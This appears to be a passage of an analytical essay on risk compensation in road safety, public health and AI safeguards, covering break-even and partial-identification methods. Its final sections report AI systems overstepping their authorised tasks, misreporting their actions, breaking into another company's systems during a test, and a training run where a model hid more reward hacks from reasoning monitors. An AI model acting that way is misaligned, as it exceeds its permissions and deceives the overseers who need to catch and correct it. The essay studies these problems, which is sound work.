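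Kahane also divides the fall in deaths per mile into a part due to vehicle technology and a part due to everything else. Between 1983 and 2012, the vehicle part fell from 87 to 44 on an index that starts at 100. The other part fell only from 51 to 43, although drunk driving declined and roads and emergency care improved. Kahane attributes this slow progress to demographic and economic trends, such as more older drivers and the move to outer suburbs. Bolder driving in safer cars would also have slowed progress, and the model cannot separate its effect from that of those trends.

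### Reviews on a schedule

The evaluations behind the model exist because NHTSA committed to doing them. It began evaluating its vehicle standards in 1975. A presidential order in 1981 and a law in 1993 then obliged federal agencies to review their existing programmes. By 2014 NHTSA had published 82 evaluations of individual standards or technologies.

The main drawback of a review is the time it takes. Allen, Dang and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluation Program Plan, 2008-2012*, say that a simple analysis of existing records can take less than a year and a complex one about two. If a contractor has to collect new data, the work takes two to four years, with surveys at the upper end because they may need extra government clearance. Studies that follow a technology as it changes can take five years or more. Existing records seldom cover behaviour, so an agency that wants to measure it has to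 collect new data, which takes longer.

The review of a safety rule can lag years behind the rule, as it did with tyre-pressure warnings. Manufacturers fitted the systems to new cars in stages over model years 2006 to 2008. A warning prevents a crash only if the driver adds air, so NHTSA planned to survey tyre pressures from 2009 and study crashes from 2012. Kahane's 2015 estimates of lives saved excluded the warnings because NHTSA had not yet evaluated them using crash data.

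### Sharing data between companies

PARTS has produced much larger samples than any one company could. For the 2025 study, nine carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles, and PARTS matched those records to 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states. Automatic emergency braking was associated with 49% fewer crashes in which a car ran into the one in front (95% confidence interval 48% to 50%).

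That narrow interval accounts only for chance. The study used crashes in which the car was hit from behind as controls, and its raw counts give a reduction of 58%. Adjusting for drivers, roads and model years lowered the estimate to 49%, a change of more than four times the width of the interval. The sample is large enough to overcome the rarity of harm in this type of crash, but what the drivers were doing is still unknown.

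The companies get anonymity in return for their data. MITRE keeps the records secure and promises never to use them for competitive purposes, and PARTS publishes results for a class of vehicle only if at least three manufacturers are in it. Each carmaker can compare its own cars only with aggregated results. Readers therefore can't learn whether one company's design makes drivers less attentive than another's. Membership is also voluntary. Nissan supplied data for the first study but not the second, and Tesla is not among the eleven members.

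Telematics data could show whether a feature was on, and the 2025 study recommended adding them. The next study, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), still had no telematics data. It found that cars with automatic braking made up a larger share of front-to-rear crashes when the driver was older or the road was curved or snowy. The system may work less well in those cases, or drivers who have it may take less care. PARTS says its analysis did not directly account for driving behaviour or exposure.

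### Staged roll-outs

A staged roll-out gives a feature to some people before others, which creates a comparison group without permanently denying anyone the feature. Toronto did this with countdown signals, though not for research. American regulators do it when they phase in a standard, as NHTSA did with more advanced air bags over model years 2004 to 2006. Manufacturers choose which models go first in a phase-in, which weakens the comparison. NHTSA reduces this problem by comparing cars of the same model built just before and just after the change.

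Choosing the order at random, as in the English and Senegalese trials of HIV prevention, would remove it. Carmakers that update software over the internet could do the same with a new driver-assistance feature, with little drawback beyond the delay.

Suppose a company has a million suitable cars and sends the update to a random half a year before the rest. Each half drives about 6 billion miles in that year. At the 2025 death rate, about 66 people would normally die in each half, a twentieth of the number needed to tell a 20% reduction from a 10% one. At the 2022 injury rate, about 4,500 would be injured, which is more than enough if the feature reduces injuries of every kind. The cars in both halves could also record speed and following distance from the first day. The comparison ends when the second half gets the update, so the company would have to base the delay on how long drivers take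 to adapt, which it will not know in advance.

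## Deciding when the response is unknown

Regulators and designers often have to choose before anyone has measured how people respond, or when the study was too small to show it. They can calculate how large the response would have to be for the feature not to be worth its cost, and judge whether a response that large is plausible. Circular A-4, the US government's guide to regulatory analysis, recommends this threshold, or break-even, analysis when an agency cannot quantify something important. The 2003 version of the guide is back in force because the government withdrew the 2023 revision in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

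### The break-even response

Suppose a feature costs C a year and would save L lives a year if everyone went on behaving as before. Once people respond, it saves (1 + f) × L. If V is the money value of preventing one death, the feature is worth its cost as long as (1 + f) × L × V is at least C. Setting the two equal gives

break-even f = (C / L) / V − 1

C / L is the cost per life saved if behaviour stays the same, so the regulator can work out the break-even without estimating f.

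Levitt and Porter roughly estimated that seat belts cost $30,000 per life saved and air bags $1.8 million, assuming the devices don't change how people drive. In their 1999 working paper, they divided the $500 million a year spent on belts by about 15,000 lives saved, and the $4 billion spent on air bags by about 2,500. The air bag result was $1.6 million, a little below the figure they later published. They left out injuries prevented, so they understated the value of both devices.

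For V, American regulators use the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026), up from $13.7 million for 2024.

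Levitt and Porter give no price year for their costs, but their crashes date from 1994 to 1997, and American consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1997. In 2025 prices, air bags therefore cost about $3.6 million per life saved and belts about $60,000. The break-even f is −0.75 for air bags and −0.996 for belts, so air bags stay worthwhile until drivers have offset about 75% of the benefit. Without adjusting the costs to 2025 prices, the air bag figure would be about 87% with either value.

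Drivers would offset 75% of the benefit of air bags by taking only 7.4% more risk, because air bags cut deaths by only about 9% (0.91 × 1.074 = 0.977). A fall in belt use could have the same effect. Air bags would no longer be worth their cost if about one belt wearer in eight stopped buckling up, and Levitt and Porter found that they would save no lives if one in six did. Levitt and Porter found belts to be about 60% effective, so driving would have to become about two and a half times as dangerous to cancel their whole benefit.

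### Harm to other people

If drivers take more risk, they also endanger people the feature does not protect. Let h be the number of extra deaths among those people for each life the feature would save if behaviour did not change. Then

break-even f = (C / L) / V + h − 1

Enough air bags to save 100 lives a year if driving did not change would cost $360 million, the official value of about 25 lives. Since air bags prevent 9% of occupant deaths, about 1,111 occupants would die without them and 1,011 with them. In the years that Cohen and Einav studied, one person died outside a vehicle for every seven inside, which adds about 159 deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and others.

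If drivers take 7% more risk, another 71 occupants die, so the air bags save 29 lives, still more than the 25 needed. If the risk to people outside also rises by 7%, another 11 of them die, and the air bags save only 18 lives, too few to be worth their cost. In the formula, h is 0.11, which moves the break-even f from −0.75 to −0.64. The actual f is −0.71, which is below the new break-even value.

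Seat belts leave a much larger margin for riskier driving. Even counting deaths outside the car, driving would have to become more than twice as dangerous before belts stopped being worthwhile.

### What users gain by responding

People who drive faster arrive sooner, but the formulas so far treat any offset as a pure loss. Suppose a feature would reduce a driver's risk by an amount worth $100 a year, and the driver responds by speeding up, giving up $60 of that safety to save time worth $80. An evaluator who counts only safety would credit the feature with $40 and reject it if it cost $50 a year. But the driver gains $120, made up of $40 in safety and $80 in time. If the faster driving does $30 of harm to pedestrians, the total gain is $90, and the feature is still worth buying at $50.

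In the economic model, a well-informed driver always gains at least the full engineering effect, because the driver could have kept it by not speeding up. Offsetting behaviour then counts as a loss only for the harm it does to others. But people who misjudge their protection, such as drivers who think an air bag is far more effective than it is, may give up safety they would rather have kept. A regulator who wants to count the extra speed as a benefit therefore needs some evidence of what drivers believe, and should not count speed that is illegal because it endangers others.

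### What incomplete data rule out

When part of the data is missing, researchers usually assume that the missing part resembles the rest and report a single estimate. The economist Charles Manski has long argued for reporting the range of answers that the data allow under credible assumptions, an approach called partial identification. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), he calls the habit of reporting exact figures on weak foundations "incredible certitude".

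Levitt and Porter's data had no record of belt use for 8% of people. They dropped these people and checked the result by assuming first that all of them had worn belts, then that none had. For cars in direct frontal crashes, the estimated protection fell from 50% to 48% under the first assumption and to 46% under the second. These checks do not cover the worst case, because belt use among the dropped people may have differed between those who died and those who survived.

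In the invented example below, 52 of 520 belted people and 80 of 400 unbelted people die. Police did not record belt use for another 80 people, of whom 12 die.

| Who wore belts among the 80 | Deaths, belted | Deaths, unbelted | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 64 of 600 | 80 of 400 | 47% |
| None of them | 52 of 520 | 92 of 480 | 48% |
| Only those who died | 64 of 532 | 80 of 468 | 30% |
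| Only those who survived | 52 of 588 | 92 of 412 | 60% |

Whatever the people with missing records did, belts were associated with a reduction of between 30% and 60%. The data rule out the possibility that belted people were no safer, but they do not establish that the reduction was 50%. Unlike a confidence interval, this range would not narrow with a larger sample if 8% of the records were still missing.

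The method also works for behaviour. Suppose a company asks 1,000 drivers for their driving records, 800 agree, and 80 of those have driven faster since getting a new feature. Between 80 and 280 of the 1,000 drivers, or 8% to 28%, have therefore sped up. If the feature cuts injuries by 20% and each driver who speeds up takes 30% more risk, f is between −0.10 and −0.34. A regulator whose break-even value of f is −0.6 can approve the feature without finding out about the other 200 drivers.

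Stronger assumptions narrow the range. If drivers who withhold their records are at least as likely to have sped up as the others, the lower limit rises from 8% to 10%. If they are exactly as likely, f has a single value, −0.12. This last assumption is harder to justify, because drivers may have withheld their records to hide that they had sped up.

### Changing the assumptions

The break-even depends on uncertain numbers. In a sensitivity analysis, the evaluator changes them one at a time, and then together, to see whether the decision changes. The table shows this analysis for air bags, with costs and values in 2025 prices.

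| Assumption | Cost per life saved | Value of a life | Break-even f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | $3.6 million | $14.2 million | −0.75 |
| Air bags prevent 13% of deaths, not 9% | $2.5 million | $14.2 million | −0.82 |
| Air bags half as effective | $7.2 million | $14.2 million | −0.49 |
| Official value of a life from 1993 | $3.6 million | $5.6 million | −0.36 |
| Half as effective, 1993 value | $7.2 million | $5.6 million | +0.29 |

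The 13% is the best estimate from earlier research, according to a 1997 review that Levitt and Porter cite. The pessimistic figure is also plausible. When Levitt and Porter compared only people in the same vehicle, their estimate for direct frontal crashes in cars fell from 16% to 9%, with a standard error of 10 points.

The value of a life changes the result more than either of these. The US Department of Transportation first set it at $2.5 million in January 1993, according to its *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008). That is about $5.6 million in 2025 prices, so the official value has risen about two and a half times as fast as prices. A regulator using the 1993 value should have worried about an offset of 36%. In the last row, the break-even is above zero, so air bags would not be worth their cost even if nobody responded to them.

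### Whether to wait for a study

More research is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. No plausible finding about driving would change the decision on seat belts, but whether research on air bags is worthwhile depends on how likely it is that changes in driving offset much of their benefit.

Suppose a feature would save 2,500 lives a year with unchanged behaviour, at the adjusted air-bag cost of $3.6 million each, or $9 billion in total. The regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that f is −0.2, in which case the feature gains $19.4 billion a year after costs, and a 20% chance that f is −1, in which case it loses $9 billion. The expected gain from adopting it is

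0.8 × 19.4 − 0.2 × 9 = $13.7 billion a year

A regulator who knew the true f would adopt the feature only in the good case. Avoiding the loss in the bad case is worth 0.2 × 9 = $1.8 billion a year. No study can be worth more than that, and a real study is worth less because it might give the wrong answer. Waiting a year for the results would cost $13.7 billion on average, so the regulator should adopt the feature now and study it in use.

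If the chance of a full offset were 60%, the expected gain would be only $2.4 billion a year, and knowing the true f would be worth $5.4 billion a year. Delaying a year for a decisive study would then be worth the cost, unless the regulator could adopt the feature now and withdraw it later. Software is easy to withdraw, but a device already installed in millions of cars is harder.

These sums need probabilities that the regulator may not have. Manski recommends combining the range of possible answers with a rule for choosing under uncertainty. One such rule, minimax regret, picks the choice whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Here, adopting the feature could cost $9 billion a year, and rejecting it could mean forgoing $19.4 billion, so the rule favours adoption.

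### The burden of proof

Disputes about risk compensation are often about which side has the burden of proof. Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020), in *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*, argue that opponents use the concept to block measures that work, and that the concept does more damage than the behaviour itself. Early in the pandemic, the World Health Organization warned that masks could create a false sense of security. Mantzari and colleagues found six randomised trials of masks that had also recorded hand washing. People given masks washed their hands no less often, and in two trials they reported washing them more.

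None of those trials was designed to test for risk compensation, and none measured how close people stood to one another. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used phone location data to compare American states and counties that introduced mask mandates on different dates. After the mandates, people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and went to restaurants more often. The net effect on infections was unclear. The extra outings also benefited the people who made them, though any resulting infections could spread to others.

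Defenders of risk compensation can fairly say that an agency that ignores it will overstate the benefits of a safety feature. Mantzari and colleagues do not deny that some people compensate, but they argue that compensation is unlikely to reach break-even, the point at which it would cancel the benefit across a population.

Testing conventions can also determine which side bears the burden of proof. In medicine, researchers commonly keep the existing treatment unless a trial rejects the hypothesis that the new one is no different. Manski gives this as an example of scientists settling on one hypothesis when the data allow several. This rule would reject air bags whenever the study was too small to show a benefit. The opposite rule, which ignores any offset from riskier driving until it is proven, would approve air bags even if drivers took 8% more risk, because few studies could detect such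 a change.

Motorcycle-helmet laws are the critics' main example of the harm that the risk-compensation argument can do. In 1967 the federal government made helmet laws a condition of some highway funding, and by 1975 nearly every state had one. Congress removed the penalty in 1976, and states began to weaken their laws, as the Governors Highway Safety Association recounts. Slate's *The Insidious Idea About “Safety” That Keeps Putting Us in Danger* argues that Peltzman's 1975 paper gave timely help to the motorcyclists' lobbying campaign. But *Federally mandating motorcycle helmets in the United States* describes opponents as arguing that the laws infringed their constitutional liberties, so risk compensation may have been only a supporting argument. It did appear in later debates. When Missouri was considering repeal, *Missouri Helmet Law Repeal?*, a post from the free-market Show-Me Institute,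 cited mixed evidence on whether laws on safety devices cause more erratic driving.

By April 2026, only 17 states and the District of Columbia required all riders to wear helmets, according to the National Safety Council's *Motorcycle Helmets*. The many repeals of such laws test whether riders offset a helmet's protection by changing how they ride. If riders offset it fully, deaths would not rise after a repeal. In IIHS's *All-rider motorcycle helmet laws* (2025), deaths rose after five of six repeals, by 21% in Arkansas, 25% in Florida, 31% in Texas, 50% in Kentucky and 100% in Louisiana. They did not change in Michigan.

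This is good evidence against a full offset, but most of these figures are not adjusted for how much people rode. IIHS estimates that helmets cut the risk of death in a crash by 37% to 42%. Even if every rider in Louisiana had worn a helmet before the repeal and none had afterwards, deaths per crash would have risen by at most 72% (1 / 0.58 = 1.72). Some of the doubling must therefore have another cause, such as more riding. KCUR (2024) reports that motorcycle deaths in Missouri rose by 47% after the state repealed its law in 2020, to a record 174 in 2023. Missouri's transport department called this a correlation, and deaths were also rising nationally in those years.

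Some opponents of helmet laws do not rely on risk compensation. Reason's *Motorcycle Helmet Laws Save Lives, but Not Very Many* finds little evidence that helmets make riders reckless, and argues that the right to ride without one should not depend on the size of the risk. An estimate of f cannot settle that argument, but the cost to other people is relevant to it. In Michigan, where deaths did not change, IIHS reports that the average insurance payment for a motorcyclist's injuries rose by 40%. After Florida let riders with at least $10,000 of medical insurance go without a helmet, the average cost of treating a motorcyclist admitted to hospital with a head injury was nearly $40,000.

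## Safeguards on AI models

Safeguards on AI models include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, automated filters (classifiers) that block harmful actions, and prompts that ask a person to approve each step. A motorcycle helmet mainly changes the rider's behaviour, but these safeguards can change the behaviour of both the model's users and the company that built it. Users may check the model's work less carefully or give it more to do, and the company may release a stronger model than it otherwise would.

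### Whether fear of harm limits developers

In the earlier model of an operator weighing activity against disaster, f is 0 for an AI company that already releases the strongest model it can build, as fast as it can. A company that withholds a far more useful model because it is dangerous is like the racing driver, and its response to a safeguard could cancel the whole benefit or even increase the overall risk. For example, training models on human feedback made them more reliable, which may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

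The obvious objection in 2024 was that companies were not holding back in any meaningful way and perhaps never would, in which case safety work would reduce harm. Much safety work also consists of testing how dangerous a model is, which can make a company more cautious. Defenders of the argument accepted that companies showed little restraint at the time, but expected more once a system could bring enormous benefits and pose large risks.

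They also warned that slow responses hide the effect. A company may take a year to turn a new safety technique into a bolder release, and accidents would fall in the meantime. A researcher who sees no change in behaviour a month after publishing the technique has learned little about the final value of f.

### Restraint in 2026

The objection is weaker now. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Some of OpenAI's other AI agents had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and held back certain larger training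 runs for longer. On 1 September it judged that Astra's new safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release, and within days it released the model, at first to a limited set of organisations.

Four weeks later OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

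Safety worries therefore hold developers back some of the time, which is the condition for a strong behavioural response. Other companies may be less restrained. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. This sounds like a behavioural response, though Anthropic might have kept the same pace with weaker measures.

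### The release that nobody observes

In November Anthropic released one model in two forms. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Misuse by Mythos users and by the public is hard to compare, even though the underlying model is the same. Mythos users are professionals whom Anthropic has approved, so they would probably misuse the model less than the public whatever the safeguards. Even a perfect comparison would give only the engineering effect. To find the net effect, a researcher would need to know what Anthropic would have done without the safeguards. It might have released the same model to everyone, restricted it to approved organisations or kept selling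 an older one.

The answer can reverse the result. Suppose a model without safeguards would lead to 100 serious incidents a year if anyone could use it, and the safeguards prevent 90 of them. If the company would have released it anyway, the safeguards save 90 incidents. If it would have kept the model in the laboratory, they add 10. When the chance of release without safeguards is p, the expected number of incidents without them is 100p, so the safeguards reduce harm only if p is above 10%. In general,

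break-even chance of release = 1 − engineering effect

Nobody outside the company can estimate p well, and its managers may not know it either. The calculation also leaves out the model's benefits and the harm people would do with a rival's model if they couldn't get this one.

When a safeguard arrives with a stronger model, the refusal rate alone can't show whether the new model is safer to release than the old one. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a reduction of 79%. But Astra is also much better at hacking, and if each request that got through did 4.8 times as much harm (41 / 8.5), the gain would disappear. This is not an estimate of the real risk, because OpenAI has other layers of protection and limits access to Astra's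 most advanced hacking abilities.

### Warnings that speed up a rival

A company's safety work can also change what its competitors do. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and helped defenders patch the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses the episode to introduce a mathematical model of such warnings.

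A laboratory has proof that its research has produced something dangerous, and it knows whether it has also made a major technical advance. It decides whether to publish the proof, at some loss to itself. The published warning contains the proof of danger but no information about any advance. Defenders act on the warning, which lowers the risk of an accident that would hurt both the laboratory and its rival.

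The rival then decides whether to speed up its own research. Proof of danger makes rushing less attractive. But advanced laboratories make dangerous findings more often, so the warning is also a sign that the laboratory is ahead, which makes catching up more valuable. A laboratory that is ahead also loses more when a rival chases it.

In Ding's numerical example, the rival gains 10 from speeding up if the laboratory is ahead and nothing otherwise, and it loses 6 by speeding up once the danger is proven. The rival therefore speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the laboratory is ahead. Among laboratories with proof of danger, 70% are ahead, so the rival would speed up after every warning if all of them had to publish. When warnings are voluntary, laboratories that are ahead keep quiet more often because they have more to lose. A smaller share of warnings then comes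 from them, and the rival may speed up after only some warnings.

Each warning changes the chance of an accident by

(extra risk if the rival speeds up × chance that it does) − risk removed by defenders

In the example, a rival speeding up adds 4 percentage points of risk and defenders remove 3, so a warning reduces the risk overall as long as the rival speeds up less than 75% of the time. Ding's main result is that voluntary warnings always reduce the risk if the laboratory's only reward for them is a lower risk of accident, because a laboratory that expected the rival's response to undo the benefit would not issue a warning.

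Outside rewards, such as subsidies or publicity, remove this guarantee. The table compares two sizes of total reward, which Ding sets at 4 and 7 units.

| | Reward of 4 | Reward of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that publish a warning | 18% | 33% |
| Other laboratories that publish a warning | 28% | 50% |
| Chance that a laboratory that warns is ahead | 60% | 61% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 61% | 100% |
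| Change in accident risk (percentage points) | −0.02 | +0.08 |

The third row hardly changes, but with the larger reward the rival goes from speeding up after 61% of published warnings to speeding up after all of them. An evaluator who studied only the warnings and who sent them would miss this and conclude that the larger reward had brought out more warnings and done no harm. Ding also finds that a confidential channel to defenders can help. In the example with the smaller reward, adding one cuts the chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning from 61% to 8%.

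The guarantee is narrow because public warnings nearly always bring publicity and the proof relies on the laboratory sharing in the harm from an accident. If a rival's rushing mainly endangers other people, a laboratory could publish a warning that helps its own users but raises the total risk.

Nobody has tested the model against real decisions. OpenAI expanded its programme giving trusted users access to cybersecurity tools shortly after Anthropic's April warning, but the programme had been running since February. Ding writes that public records cannot establish whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the dates of training runs and releases with OpenAI's plans from before the warning, and separate faster research from wider access for defenders.

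### How closely people supervise AI agents

There is more evidence about users, most of it on AI agents that write software. An agent is a model with tools that let it act, for instance by running commands on a computer. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each action. Like other warnings, these prompts protect people only if they read them.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The longest stretches of unsupervised work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, though a typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds.

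Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic concludes that they had switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. They may also have interrupted more because an agent left alone makes more mistakes. The data do not show whether they stepped in before any damage occurred.

Self-selection could explain part of the trend. Suppose 20% of newcomers prefer automatic approval, and they are three times as likely as the others to reach 750 sessions. They would then make up 43% of the people who get that far (0.6 / 1.4), even if nobody had changed their habits. Following the same people over time would show whether their habits change.

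*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment that measured attention directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run if approved. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was already low early in a session, at about 17%, and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This gives an f for the prompts of about −0.7 relative to the early rate (5 / 17 − 1).

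Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier that approves or blocks actions without asking the user, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 commands that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own code and had little to lose, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. If the researchers did not randomly choose when the dangerous command appeared, some of the decline may reflect differences between people, because those who click through prompts fastest reach the 50th sooner. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, independently proposes that they review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. It also suggests that developers who watch the agent and interrupt it pay less attention to approval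 requests, which would fit Anthropic's figures on experienced users.

Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to take a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they are still checking some of its work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers also supervise an agent when they configure it, plan the work and verify the results. The approval rate is therefore a poor measure of overall supervision.

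### The net effect of replacing the prompts

Anthropic also compared the two systems in real use. Among sessions flagged by its safety monitoring, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose which system to use, and people who choose auto mode may work on safer projects. The data also include only flagged sessions, which creates a selection problem like the one in records of fatal crashes. If auto mode changes which sessions get flagged, the two percentages come from different kinds of session.

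Even if both figures are right, they are rates, so total harm also depends on how much work people give the agent. Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and that the agent works for longer without interruption. If harm grows with the number of changes, total harm would be 2.4 × 1.25 / 6.3 = 0.48 of its old level. To cancel the benefit, people would have to give the agent about 2.6 times as much work. That is a large increase, but use of these agents is growing fast for many reasons. An Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions found that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

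The benefit also depends on what each user did before. An earlier test found that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this a substantial improvement for someone who had switched off all approvals, but arguably a step backwards for someone who had carefully checked every action. Before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval checks switched off, so an average over all users mixes large gains with possible losses.

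### Possible natural experiments

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Enterprise customers, and people who used Claude Code through other companies' cloud services, had to opt in for the time being. Users who had already set their own default kept it. A researcher could use difference-in-differences to compare harmful actions among users who got the new default and those who did not. The default would serve as an instrument for auto mode use, as seat-belt laws did for seat-belt use in Cohen and Einav's study.

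The comparison would need parallel trends before August, as well as data on total working time and on harm in all sessions, including those the monitoring did not flag. Only Anthropic has most of these records. It could have produced better evidence by first switching the default for a random group of users.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). Researchers could use the withdrawal to study where people go when they lose a model. Suppose the withdrawn models would have led to 10 harmful incidents in those 19 days. If 70% of their use moved to models with weaker safeguards, and the same use led to 1.5 times as many incidents there, there would be 10.5 incidents,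 slightly more than without the withdrawal.

Nobody seems to have published figures on where these users went. Each company holds only its own usage records, so it cannot tell whether a customer who left went to a rival. The period was also short, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so its service was not an undisturbed comparison. Even complete records would show only how users responded to losing a model, not how Anthropic would have behaved with weaker safeguards.

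### When training changes the indicator

An AI model under test can also change in response to measurement. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run in which the scoring put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning during training, so anyone tracking those words would have seen a large improvement. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks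 also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 = 4.1).

Training rewarded the model for reasoning that looked clean, much as the Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel in time to avoid a warning. The model was not taking more risk as a result of feeling safer, so this is not risk compensation. In a comparable run without the pressure on its reasoning, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure probably caused the change. This was a small run that Google did not use for any released model, and the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. Google could detect the problem because it also examined the solutions, which the pressure had not made any cleaner.
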